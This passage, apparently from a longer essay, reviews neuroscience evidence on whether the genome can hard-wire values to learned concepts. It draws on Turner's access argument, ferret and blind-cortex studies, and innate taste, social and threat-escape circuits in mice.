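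There is less evidence about how far real brain wiring can be compressed. *Unveiling and Steering Connectome Organization with Interpretable Latent Variables* (2025) reports compact descriptions of parts of the fruit fly's brain that preserve important features of the wiring. But a computer can find such a description even if the fly's genome uses a different one.

### The genome as a generative model

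In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose a general account of how a genome relates to an organism. They reject the popular comparison with a blueprint because parts of the genome don't correspond to parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building. They also reject the comparison with a program, which wrongly suggests an explicit series of steps. They think a recipe is closer, since a baker sets up the conditions and leaves much of the work to chemistry, but that this comparison explains too little about the mechanism.

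They compare the genome instead to the middle of an autoencoder, a type of artificial neural network. The network's encoder compresses an image, such as a picture of a horse, into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and its decoder expands such a list into an image. After training on many images of horses, the decoder can produce new ones, which makes it part of a generative model. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the latent variables and the developing embryo is the decoder.

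A single latent variable can affect many features of the image, and one feature can depend on many variables. Similarly, most traits depend on many genetic variants with tiny effects, and many variants affect several traits. If Mitchell and Cheney are right, even a completely innate fear might not correspond to any single stretch of DNA, so failing to find a "gene for" the fear would not show that it was learned.

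The decoder also matters in this comparison. A trained decoder holds a great deal of information, so a short list of latent variables can understate how much it takes to draw a horse. Physics provides part of an embryo's decoder, so the genome only has to constrain how proteins fold and cells stick together, without encoding the physics of these processes. The egg also supplies proteins and chemical marks on the DNA, but Mitchell and Cheney point out that the previous generation's DNA directed the production of both. The egg is therefore probably not a second large store of information about the brain.

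They offer the generative model as an analogy and leave open how much self-organising physical processes contribute. Biologists already knew much of the supporting evidence, so the proposal mainly organises existing findings.

### Compressible abilities and fixed positions

The experiments with artificial networks suggest that an ability can be innate even if the genome is too small to list every connection in its circuit, as long as a short set of rules can generate that circuit. They do not settle whether this holds for values, because they tested only digits, photographs, games and simple control tasks, none of which is close to recognising a threat to a child's future.

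They also do not weaken the access argument, because the researchers fixed the positions of the inputs and outputs in advance. In the digit experiment, the pixel in row 5, column 9 has the same label in every generation, and so does the output neuron for "3". The g-network can therefore learn a rule that connects certain pixels to that output. The fly's smell neurons are similar, since they acquire their types and surface proteins before the fly smells anything.

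A concept that forms later has no such label. If different neurons came to represent a newly learned symbol in each p-network, the g-network would have no label for "the neurons that represent the new symbol".

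## Why the genome cannot easily refer to a learned concept

A newborn has no concept of death, so no neurons in its brain represent one yet. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, which appeared in July 2022, Turner argued that the genome therefore can't wire up a fear of death directly, however many bits it holds. His argument has four steps:

1. People learn concepts such as "death" in the course of their lives, probably in a cortex that starts out with random connections.
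2. Before a person learns the concept, nothing determines which neurons will represent it or what pattern of activity will stand for it.
3. A hard-wired circuit needs a fixed place to connect to.
4. The genome therefore cannot specify a circuit that responds to the thought of death.

Turner defines such a circuit as one that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. A circuit that fires at the sight of blood doesn't meet this strict standard, because it would fire when the person saw a nosebleed but not when they lay in bed worrying about dying.

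A genetic rule for wiring neurons does not avoid the problem, because no cell carries a marker for "death" before the person learns the concept. Some critics reply that the genome could refer to a concept through cues or predictions, without specifying a fixed location. Brain research bears most directly on the claim that a concept's location in the brain and its neural code are not fixed before learning.

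Turner compares the genome to a designer who wants to build an AI that values trees. Once trained, the AI will have a concept of a tree, and a rule could reward it based on how many trees it believes exist. But the designer has to write the rule before training, when no part of the network represents trees. The designer could look inside the network later and revise the rule, whereas a child's DNA is fixed at conception.

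If the argument works for death, it also works for many other thoughts. Turner lists eleven mental events that he thinks no inherited circuit can detect. They include thinking about one's family, thinking about cheating on a partner, noticing a sunk cost, suspecting a scam and believing that someone else has higher status. Another is learning that animals are made of cells and fitting this into what one already knows about animals. He makes an exception for sensory inputs, so he allows for a detector of cute faces.

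He concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

- The genome has found a way to reach learned concepts, and AI developers could do the same.
- The genome has found a way that AI developers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly reach the vast majority of interesting mental events.

Turner argues that the genome cannot reach them. The list doesn't support this view, since it covers almost every possibility, so the argument depends entirely on the four steps. "The vast majority" also leaves room for exceptions. For example, the genome could specify a circuit for thoughts about other people but none for sunk costs.

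Turner first put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for thoughts about other people below 4%. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave about 8% to the broader claim that the genome accesses several interesting mental events. On 29 August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. He gives no calculation for any of these figures. Lehrman's criticism seems a weak reason for lowering the estimate, because it concerns how chicks come to peck, which doesn't require the genome to refer to a learned concept.

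Turner acknowledges that evolution has an advantage over the AI designer, because it can try out a huge number of brains. Trial and error might find the right connection if the concept of "death" always formed in the same place in the brain. But if the place varies, a mutation that connected fear to "death" in a mother might connect it to "Tuesday" in her daughter, so the mutation would have no consistent effect for selection to favour.

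### Region and code

How much a concept's location varies between brains depends on how precisely the location must be specified. Suppose Anna and Ben each use four neurons, in exactly the same spot, to represent both "death" and "holiday". A 1 stands for an active neuron and a 0 for a silent one.

| Thought | Anna's neurons | Ben's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Holiday | 0 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 |

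A circuit that fires when the first and third neurons are active would respond to thoughts of death in Anna and of holidays in Ben. A circuit that adds up the activity of all four neurons would respond equally to both thoughts in both people. No fixed circuit can detect "death" in both Anna and Ben, even though the region is perfectly predictable.

Learning from a random start can easily produce this kind of variation. If two neurons in the middle layer of an artificial network swap places and keep all their connections, the network's output stays the same. A middle layer of ten neurons can therefore be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways that all work equally well, and chance determines which one training produces. Brains are more constrained, because their neurons have physical positions and many of them connect mainly to nearby cells.

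### Pointing to a location

Sutskever based a proposal on this fact about nearby connections. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that cortical neurons communicate mostly with their neighbours, so neurons that work together on a task such as speech have to form a region. Most regions are in about the same place in everyone. He suggested that evolution may therefore have specified a location in the brain, like GPS coordinates, and made people care about whatever activates it.

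Turner had considered a similar idea, that all brains might build their concepts in much the same order, from edges to shapes to people, with each new concept forming at a predictable position relative to the earlier ones. An inherited circuit could then find "person" at a certain distance from the area that detects edges.

Turner objects that people born blind develop very different functional areas. Their concept of a person is therefore probably somewhere else in the brain, and a circuit that checked the usual place would miss it. They would then lack any concern for others that depended on this circuit. Since blind people do care about others, he thinks the circuit either matters little or, more likely, doesn't exist.

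Patel also raised blindness. He said that in people born blind, another sense takes over the visual part of the cortex, and he guessed that they still want others to like them. Sutskever agreed and added what he considered a stronger objection. Some children lose half of their brain to surgery and still have all their brain regions, all in the remaining hemisphere. He concluded that the locations of brain regions are not fixed and that his own proposal was false.

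These objections work only if the relevant region moved or changed function and the value survived in the same people. If the region kept its location and function, a circuit connected to it would still work, so the value's survival would not support the objections.

### Ferrets with rerouted vision

Experiments on ferrets have tested how far a brain region's function depends on its input. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000, *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*) cut off the normal input to newborn ferrets' auditory thalamus, which relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input.

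In normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to lines at one angle, and those tuned to similar angles sit together. The researchers showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones and imaged their brain activity. The rewired auditory cortex was as selective for angle as normal visual cortex. Recordings from 42 individual cells in rewired auditory cortex and 48 in normal visual cortex gave the same result. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the patterns.

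The map of preferred angles was less orderly in the rewired ferrets. Visual cortex contains points around which the preferred angles fan out like the blades of a pinwheel. There were 1.1 of these points per square millimetre in the rewired cortex and 4.5 in normal visual cortex. The wiring within the cortex had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot revealed about 12 patches of connected cells in both rewired auditory cortex and visual cortex, but only 4 in normal auditory cortex.

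Roe, Pallas and colleagues found in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that the rewired cortex contained a map of the visual field instead of the usual map of sound frequencies. Roe and colleagues later reported, in 1992, that cells in the rewired cortex responded to larger patches of the visual field than cells in normal visual cortex.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur then tested whether ferrets treat such signals as light or as sound. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the researchers rewired only one half of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left when a light reached the normal half and right when they heard a sound. When a light reached the rewired half, the ferrets went left, as they did for other lights.

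They could also distinguish coarse from fine stripes through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than through the normal one. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that damage to the normal visual relay made little difference to how well they detected light. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced their response to light but not to sound.

An inherited circuit connected to one spot in the auditory cortex would respond to a certain pitch in a normal ferret and to light from a certain direction in a rewired one. A cortical neuron's position therefore does not determine what it represents.

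Makin and Krakauer interpret the results more cautiously. They argue that the auditory and visual cortex have much the same basic layout and may perform similar operations on whatever input they receive, as the original researchers had also suggested. It is unclear whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which has a different layout. Their interpretation has little effect on the access argument, because the content still came from the input.

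But outside the laboratory, a ferret's auditory cortex consistently receives sound, so evolution could rely on that region's position. The researchers also tested vision and hearing, not what the ferrets wanted, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a value survives rewiring.

### The visual cortex of blind people

People born blind come closer to a test of both conditions. Bedny and colleagues reported in 2011 that in this group the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, responds to language, though it normally handles vision. *Prevalence of increases in functional connectivity in visual, somatosensory and language areas* describes this as the current consensus. The response grows with the complexity of the language, according to *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*. In *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the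 blind*, activity in this area also followed the rhythm of intelligible speech.

This is a striking change in how the occipital cortex is used, but language still uses its usual areas. *The role of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex in speech processing* describes the language network of blind people as very similar to that of sighted people, with the occipital cortex added. A circuit connected to the usual language areas would therefore still receive its usual input.

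Makin and Krakauer doubt that the visual cortex takes on a new function in blind people. In one experiment, magnetic pulses to the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made when reading Braille. But these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that controls the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex only assists with touch. The pulses' effects also spread to other parts of the brain.

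Surgery on children born with dense cataracts gives further reason for doubt. Some had the operation as late as age 12 and could see something immediately. They also experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make equal bars look unequal. This would be hard to explain if other senses had completely taken over their visual cortex, though some of the children may have had a little sight before the operation.

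In blind people, many specialised visual areas seem to stay in the same place and process the same kind of information, but receive it from other senses. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* reports that an area for visual motion responds to moving sounds and touches, and that faces, tools and scenes presented through sound activate areas arranged much as they are in sighted people.

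Faces matter most here because Turner's example was the concept of a person. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (Arbel, Heimler and Amedi, 2022), adults who had been blind from birth learned to recognise faces through a device that turns images into sound. Their fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain that contains the usual face area, responded more strongly to the faces than to other kinds of image. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (Plaza, Renier and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with simple drawings of faces, but only in the left hemisphere.

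These findings weaken Turner's objection from blindness. He inferred that the concept of a person must be in a radically different position in a blind person's brain, but the area for faces, at least, seems to be in the same place in blind and sighted people. If the same is true of the area for thinking about people, a circuit connected to it could work in both groups. The face experiments do not show whether it is true, because recognising the shape of a face is only a small part of understanding what a person is, and blind people usually know their friends by voice and conversation.

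Deaf cats provide causal evidence of the same pattern. Makin and Krakauer describe a study of three cats that lost their hearing eight days after birth. The researchers temporarily switched off one auditory area by cooling it. In hearing cats, this made it harder to locate sounds on the opposite side but did not affect vision. When the area was cooled in the deaf cats, they could barely locate visual targets on that side. The area seems to have kept its role in locating things but switched from hearing to vision. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first arrive, had no effect on the deaf cats' vision.

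### Children with one working hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a series of 71 children, on average 7.2 years old at surgery, whose cognitive performance changed little. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis* cites a 2024 study of 44 patients, 64% of whom had stable cognitive function afterwards. A child whose function is stable may still be impaired, because severe epilepsy can cause impairment long before the operation.

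Language is the most useful test because it usually depends mainly on the left hemisphere. In *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, Varadkar and Tisdall (2016) summarise results for six children who had their left hemisphere surgically disconnected between the ages of 4.1 and 8.4. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal over 3 to 8.3 years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing statements.

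Language can therefore survive the loss of its main region, though not perfectly, but it does not move to an arbitrary new place. *Arterial Presumed Perinatal Ischemic Stroke* reports that after a stroke around birth damages the left hemisphere, frontal and temporal areas on the right process sentences.

Makin and Krakauer point out that these right-hemisphere areas mirror the damaged ones and are already active during language in most people, though less strongly. They reproduce scans of someone born without a left temporal lobe, whose language activity is in the same areas. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* reports that damage to either hemisphere in childhood can leave lasting language problems, and suggests that both hemispheres normally contribute to language.

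Sutskever's objection is therefore weaker than he thought. It works against a circuit that connects to one location in one hemisphere. But the genome builds both hemispheres with largely the same instructions, so it would probably place a matching circuit in each. If one hemisphere were lost, the circuit in the other would still be next to the right region.

He also assumes that these children still want others to like them. This is plausible, but the outcomes reported above concern only language and general cognition.

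### A predictable place for reading

Reading is the best evidence that something learned can have a predictable place in the brain. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so a brain area for reading has had little opportunity to evolve. Yet in literate people the visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere, responds to written words and lies in much the same place in each reader.

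In *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, Li, Osher and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of this area in babies less than a week old. They used resting brain scans to measure how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. The future reading area was already more closely linked to the language regions than neighbouring visual areas were. Adults showed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that innate connections provide a scaffold, and that experience with print then turns this patch into a reading area.

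According to *The reading brain*, the brain area used for reading lies where pathways for vision and language meet. Reading needs detailed visual input and access to language, and few places in the brain have both. This explains how reading could develop in a consistent location without any genetic instruction about reading.

Learning still matters. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* found stronger connectivity with the emerging reading area in children who had begun to read than in those who hadn't.

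An inherited circuit could therefore connect to the reading area years before a child learned any letters. It could detect that the child was reading, but hardly what the child was reading about. The area learns French words in one child and Arabic words in another, so no fixed connection could pick out the written word for "death" in both. A region can also keep its connections while its content changes. In people born blind, the area's connections probably stay much the same, but *The role of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex in speech processing* suggests that its activity during Braille reading may partly reflect language in general.

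### From a region to a single concept

Most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow. Each point in the image averages the activity of a very large number of neurons, so functional MRI can locate a face area but usually cannot show which neurons represent a particular idea.

Some researchers look for finer information by comparing patterns of brain activity across many points. Makin and Krakauer describe a study in which blind people heard sounds from categories of natural objects and sighted people saw pictures of the same categories. In a region on the underside of the brain, pairs of categories with similar patterns in one group tended to have similar patterns in the other.

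This is evidence of a shared organisation, but people could share it and still use different codes. The method measures how much the patterns for two categories differ within each group, then checks whether these differences match between groups. Anna's patterns for "death" and "holiday" differ in all four neurons, and so do Ben's. These differences would match perfectly, even though a circuit that detected "death" in Anna would detect "holiday" in Ben.

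In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, the early visual areas of blind people responded to spoken words, and some parts responded more to words for places. But activity in these areas gave little information about finer differences in meaning, in either blind or sighted people. One possible explanation the paper proposes is that concepts are more spread out or less systematic in the occipital cortex of blind people. Another is that these areas process sentences more than single words.

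The case for unpredictable codes is therefore still indirect. It depends on what we know about learning systems and on the fact that people learn different things from different experiences. The direct test would be to compare the neurons that represent an abstract concept such as "death" in two people, which none of these experiments did.

Turner's argument can hold even if the cortex has much innate structure. He thinks the cortex likely learns everything from scratch, and he treats this as a simple sufficient condition for his conclusion. In a footnote he says that values could be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex does not learn everything this way. Makin and Krakauer argue that genes largely determine how the cortex is organised. If they are right, Turner's picture of a random cortex is wrong, but the genome still could not detect the thought of death unless the code for it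 were also predictable.

Innate brain structure could still support cruder circuits. If thinking about people always activates the same region, an inherited circuit could add up the activity there and produce a small reward, which might make people generally interested in one another. The circuit would produce the same reward for thoughts of a friend and an enemy, or of a friend's wedding and a friend's funeral, if both thoughts activated the region equally. An inherited circuit for sunk costs is even less likely, because a sunk cost can involve a film ticket, a marriage or a war, and no known region responds to all of these and nothing else.

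## What the genome builds directly: detectors, drives and reflexes

The tongue cells that detect sugar specialise before they are exposed to any, and they connect to the brain by much the same route in every animal of a species. The genome can therefore link them to a response, which it cannot easily do for neurons that only later come to represent death. Biologists have traced several such links from sensor to behaviour.

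### Taste

A sugar molecule binds to a receptor on a taste cell, and the signal travels through the brainstem to the insula, the part of the cortex that handles taste. The animal's response depends on which type of cell was active, not on which molecule activated it. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* describes mice that were attracted to bitter tastes because their sweet-sensing cells carried a receptor for bitter substances. The genome therefore only needs to connect one type of cell to approach and another to rejection. The separation between cell types may not be perfect, since some taste cells respond to several tastes.

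Human babies react to tastes before they have had much chance to learn. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner gave newborns drops of sweet and bitter solutions. The sweet drops relaxed their faces and started them sucking, and the bitter ones made them gape and grimace. He saw similar reactions in babies born without most of the cerebral hemispheres, so the brainstem can probably produce these reactions on its own.

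The cortex also plays a part in taste. In *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2015), from Charles Zuker's laboratory, studied two patches of mouse insula about 2 millimetres apart, one that responds to sweet and one to bitter. They made neurons in one patch or the other sensitive to light, then activated them through an optical fibre. Mice came to prefer a chamber where the light activated the sweet patch and to avoid one where it activated the bitter patch. Thirsty mice stopped drinking plain water when the light activated the bitter patch, and some gagged and tried to clean their mouths. Mice that were not very thirsty licked plain water eagerly if each lick activated the sweet patch.

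To find out whether the mice had learned these reactions, the researchers repeated the test in mice that lacked TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to signal sweet and bitter. These mice had never tasted either, yet they responded the same way.

In another test, mice learned to lick after tasting something bitter or slightly salty and to hold back after tasting something sweet. When the researchers paired the salty solution with light on the sweet patch, the mice held back. The light seems to have produced something like a sweet taste, not just a general feeling of pleasure.

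The result counts against Turner's view that the cortex probably learns everything from scratch, because stimulating a predictable patch of cortex had a predictable effect before the mice had the relevant experience. But *The Insula and Taste Learning* describes the hard-wired map as disputed. The light may also have activated nearby cells that handle pleasure or signals from the internal organs. And sugar still affects mice without TRPM5, which come to prefer sugar water to plain water, apparently because their bodies detect the calories.

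Experience can also change the response to a taste. In *Neural coding in gustatory cortex reflects consumption decisions*, Raymond, Chapman and colleagues (2026) taught mice to avoid salt. About as many cells in the taste cortex responded to salt as before, and just as strongly, but the overall pattern of their activity changed.

### Hunger, parenting and company

A fixed liking for sugar would be a poor guide for an animal that had just eaten. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, adjusts behaviour to the state of the body. Its AgRP neurons promote hunger, and its POMC neurons promote fullness.

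*Hypothalamic neuronal circuits regulating hunger-induced taste modification* reports that mice licked moderately sweet water faster when researchers activated hunger-promoting AgRP neurons that connect to another part of the hypothalamus. To test whether the water simply tasted sweeter, the researchers taught mice to avoid sugar water by making them ill after they drank it, then offered it at different strengths. Activating the neurons did not change which strengths the mice avoided. The neurons therefore seem to make sugar more attractive without making it easier to detect.

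A pup's smell and ultrasonic calls prompt an adult mouse to pick it up in its mouth and carry it to the nest. Much of mouse parenting depends on neurons in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, that make a signalling molecule called galanin. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reports that destroying these neurons severely impaired parenting in both sexes, and that activating them stopped virgin males from killing pups. *Neural Contributions of the Hypothalamus to Parental Behaviour* reports that activation also increased retrieving and grooming but had no effect on other parental behaviours, so these neurons control only part of what a parent does.

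Virgin females also retrieve pups (*Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*). Those pups cannot be their own, so the circuit apparently responds to pups in general, and a mouse needs no concept of "my offspring" to use it. Virgin males often attack pups but start to retrieve them after mating and living with a female. The inherited circuits allow opposite responses to the same pup, depending on the adult's history.

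Wanting company is closer to the social desires that puzzled Sutskever. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sister when they met again. After five days of isolation, an hour together was enough to satisfy the mouse.

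Researchers in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard recorded from neurons in the preoptic part of the hypothalamus while a mouse was separated from its companion and then reunited with it. One group of neurons was active when the mouse was alone, fell silent when its companion arrived and became active again when the companion left. A separate group became active at the reunion. When the researchers activated the isolation neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided the place where they had been stimulated, which suggests that the stimulation was unpleasant. Inhibiting the same neurons weakened the response to a reunion.

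Touch seems to be the signal that ends the isolation. The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice* reports that the reunion neurons become active after a solitary mouse is touched, which lessens its need for company. The strain with the strongest response is blind, and restoring its sight made no difference, so these mice do not need to see their companions. The circuit could motivate an animal to stay near others, but it would not by itself enable a person to know what their colleagues think of them.

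Six strains of mice differed widely in how strongly they responded to a reunion. This suggests that genes affect the strength of the drive for company, though mothers of different strains may also raise their young differently. People may have a similar drive. Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave social interaction* describes an experiment in which people who had been isolated said they craved company. Pictures of people laughing together activated the same region of their brains as pictures of food did in people who were fasting. This doesn't show that the craving is innate, because adults have had years to learn the value of company.

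### A shadow overhead

A mouse has little time to learn that hawks and owls are dangerous. In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put mice in a box with a computer monitor for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. When a mouse reached the middle of the box, a black disc appeared above it and grew to ten times its width in a quarter of a second. The first time they saw the disc, most of the ten mice ran to the nest, three of them setting off before it had finished growing, and the others froze.

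The response depends on a narrow set of features. No mouse fled within a second when the disc was white, when a dark disc faded in without growing, or when a white disc shrank. A black disc expanding beneath the floor had no effect. Mice did not flee rapidly when the disc expanded ten times slower, and they fled more slowly when it expanded ten times faster. The circuit therefore responds to a proxy for a predator, a dark shape growing overhead at about the speed of an attack, so a mouse can flee a hawk without having a concept of one.

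The signal passes directly from the retina to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, and then to other midbrain areas, including the dorsal periaqueductal grey, whose neurons can start an escape. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* reports that 58 mice that had never seen the disc either fled and then froze or froze immediately, and links the two responses to diverging pathways.

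Experience affects whether a mouse flees or freezes. Yilmaz and Meister, who moved from Harvard to Caltech during their study, found that their Harvard mice always fled but some of their Caltech mice froze. They suspect that differences in housing were the cause.

In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022) tested the influence of experience by keeping three-week-old mice in darkness for a week, then showing them the disc. These mice fled in 22% of trials, compared with 54% for mice raised in normal light, and froze about four times as often as those mice. A week later, mice that had seen the disc at the end of their week in darkness no longer fled less often than normally raised mice. The mice reacted to the threat even after missing a week of visual experience, but that experience normally made them more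 likely to flee.

Evolution can also alter the choice. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025) compared two closely related species of deer mice in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*. *Peromyscus maniculatus* lives in dense vegetation, while the oldfield mouse (*Peromyscus polionotus*) lives in open fields, where a running animal may be easier to see. When a disc expanded once above them, 21 of 28 *maniculatus* ran, but only 6 of 26 oldfield mice did. The mice had grown up in the laboratory, so different experiences with predators could not explain the gap.

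The oldfield mouse also escaped, but it needed a stimulus about twice as strong. Neurons in the superior colliculus that receive visual input were equally sensitive in both species. The difference appeared further along the pathway, in the dorsal periaqueductal grey. Activating neurons there made *maniculatus* speed up but did not have this effect in oldfield mice. Inhibiting them in *maniculatus* delayed its escape to match that of the oldfield mouse. Evolution seems to have changed how readily the detector's signal causes flight, rather than the detector itself. Such a change might require little new genetic information.

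### Burrows and Lehrman's objection

These two species also dig different burrows. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel, while *maniculatus* digs a short burrow with no escape tunnel. Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) crossed the species and found that the hybrids dug like oldfield mice. They then crossed the hybrids with *maniculatus* and compared each offspring's burrow with its DNA. Three regions of the genome were associated with the length of the entrance tunnel and another with whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel, so the two features could be inherited separately.

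Metz and colleagues (2017) found that oldfield mouse pups began to dig at about 17 days old, roughly ten days earlier than *maniculatus* pups, and that even their small burrows could have escape tunnels. In the fostering experiment from the same study, pups still dug like their biological parents.

These two studies do not identify the circuit through which a mouse's DNA shapes the tunnel it digs. A region of the genome associated with long tunnels might simply affect how long a mouse keeps digging.

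Lehrman had this kind of gap in mind when he objected in 1953 to calling pecking innate. He relied on research by Zing-Yang Kuo, who had cut windows in eggshells in the 1930s and watched the chick embryos. At about three days, the heartbeat rocked the embryo's head up and down. Later, the embryo bent its own neck when something touched it, and its beak opened as its head moved. Fluid then entered its mouth, and it began to swallow. On Kuo's account, a newly hatched chick has already had days of experience with each part of a peck.

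Later work weakened this account. Viktor Hamburger and his colleagues found in the 1960s that chick embryos still move when they receive no sensory input, so touch may matter less than Kuo thought. Lorenz also replied to Lehrman that even if pecking develops through movements in the egg, natural selection is still needed to explain why these movements produce an action so well suited to picking up grain, which the embryo has never seen.

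Lorenz asked where the fit between behaviour and environment comes from, and Lehrman asked how the behaviour grows, so both could be right. But Lehrman's objection limits what experiments can establish, because raising an animal without some experience shows only whether it needed that experience. Mice without TRPM5 did not need to taste sugar, and oldfield pups did not need to live with oldfield parents, but both had many other experiences. The cells behind social drives may also need certain sensory input. NOMIS Foundation's *Understanding the Instinctive Drive for Social Interactions* reports that the vomeronasal organ, which detects chemical signals from other animals, has a major role in when cell types in the preoptic area mature.

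### Faces

Faces are a good case for Lehrman's question because researchers can keep an animal from seeing faces while leaving the rest of its visual experience largely intact.

In 1991, Mark Johnson, John Morton and their colleagues moved head-shaped boards slowly past newborn babies, some less than an hour old. The babies turned their eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than one with the same features scrambled. Johnson and Morton proposed two systems. The first, probably outside the cortex, directs a newborn's attention to anything with roughly the layout of a face. Three dark blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth may be enough. The second, in the cortex, learns what faces look like from what the first makes the baby look at.

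The inherited part could be even simpler. Later experiments found that newborns also prefer non-face patterns with more elements in the upper half. A general preference for top-heavy patterns would usually lead newborns to look at faces, since little else they see at close range has two dark spots above one. Either way, the genome need not contain a description of a face.

Researchers can't keep human babies from seeing faces for long, but Yoichi Sugita (2008) raised infant macaques for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any. Their caretakers wore hoods, and the monkeys had toys and other things to look at. When he then showed them photographs, they looked longer at faces than at objects, and they could tell apart individual faces of both humans and monkeys. For the next month, each monkey saw the faces of only one species. This experience narrowed the ability they had started with,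 so that each monkey could still tell apart faces of the species it had seen but had great difficulty with the other.

Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues (2017) found what looks like the opposite. They raised three macaques without letting them see faces, then scanned their brains. Normal macaques develop patches of visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. The face-deprived monkeys developed no such patches, although they had patches for other categories, including hands, and a normal map of the visual field.

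The brain scans are consistent with Sugita's main finding. A crude, innate detector outside the cortex could make a monkey prefer to look at faces even if its cortex had no area devoted to them. The cortex could tell faces apart using cells that respond to many kinds of shape, and a face area would then form only once the monkey had seen enough faces.

However, the two studies do conflict on where the monkeys looked. Arcaro and his colleagues found that their deprived monkeys did not look preferentially at faces. The monkeys looked more at hands, which had brought them food and toys all their lives. The researchers concluded that looking at faces is not innate.

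Differences between the tests might explain this. Sugita compared faces with objects, whereas Arcaro's monkeys could look at faces and hands in the same scene, so a strong learned interest in hands might have outweighed a weak innate preference for faces. An early preference could also fade in an animal that never sees a face. Babies follow moving face patterns less after the first month or so, and Johnson and Morton took this to mean that the cortex was taking over control of the behaviour. No one has tested either explanation on the two groups of monkeys, and both groups were small. The evidence for an inherited bias towards face-like patterns is therefore stronger in newborn babies than in monkeys that have gone months without seeing a face.

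Arcaro's group also suggested that face areas form in the same place in every monkey because monkeys look straight at faces. Faces then keep activating the part of the visual map that represents the centre of gaze, and the nearby cortex specialises in them. This can't be the whole explanation in humans, since the usual face area also responds to faces in people blind from birth. Inherited connections probably also help to fix its position. On this account, a crude bias in what a baby looks at and a suitable place in the cortex would be innate, and the baby would learn about faces from experience.

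### The steering subsystem

Most of the circuits that detect threats, measure hunger and prompt parenting lie below the cortex. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a general account of the brain that separates such circuits from those that learn. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains it in the magazine Asterisk. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, acquires its content during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and produces reflexes, drives and the rewards that train the learning subsystem.

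The steering subsystem rewards things that usually lead to survival and reproduction, such as food, warmth and play. Survival and reproduction themselves would be useless as rewards, because by the time an animal could learn from failing at them, it would already be dead or childless.

It needs its own senses to produce such signals. Marblestone told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that the superior colliculus can innately detect faces and threats. The mouse experiments support his claim about threats. His claim about faces has less direct support, because watching a newborn's eyes follow a pattern does not show which part of its brain recognised the pattern.

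The sweet and bitter patches of the insula don't fit Byrnes's division neatly, because they are in the cortex but seem to affect behaviour without any prior experience of taste. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* reports that the two patches connect to different parts of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, and that activating one connection increases licking while activating the other reduces it. Byrnes's theory can allow for some innate wiring in the cortex, but the boundary between the subsystems is probably less sharp than their names suggest.

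Marblestone argues that the distribution of cell types in the brain also supports the theory. In 2023, several teams published atlases that sorted brain cells by which genes were active in them. He cites a study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. An atlas of the human brain by Kimberly Siletti and colleagues, based on more than three million cell nuclei from three donors, also found great diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain. The cortex has fewer types than its size might suggest.

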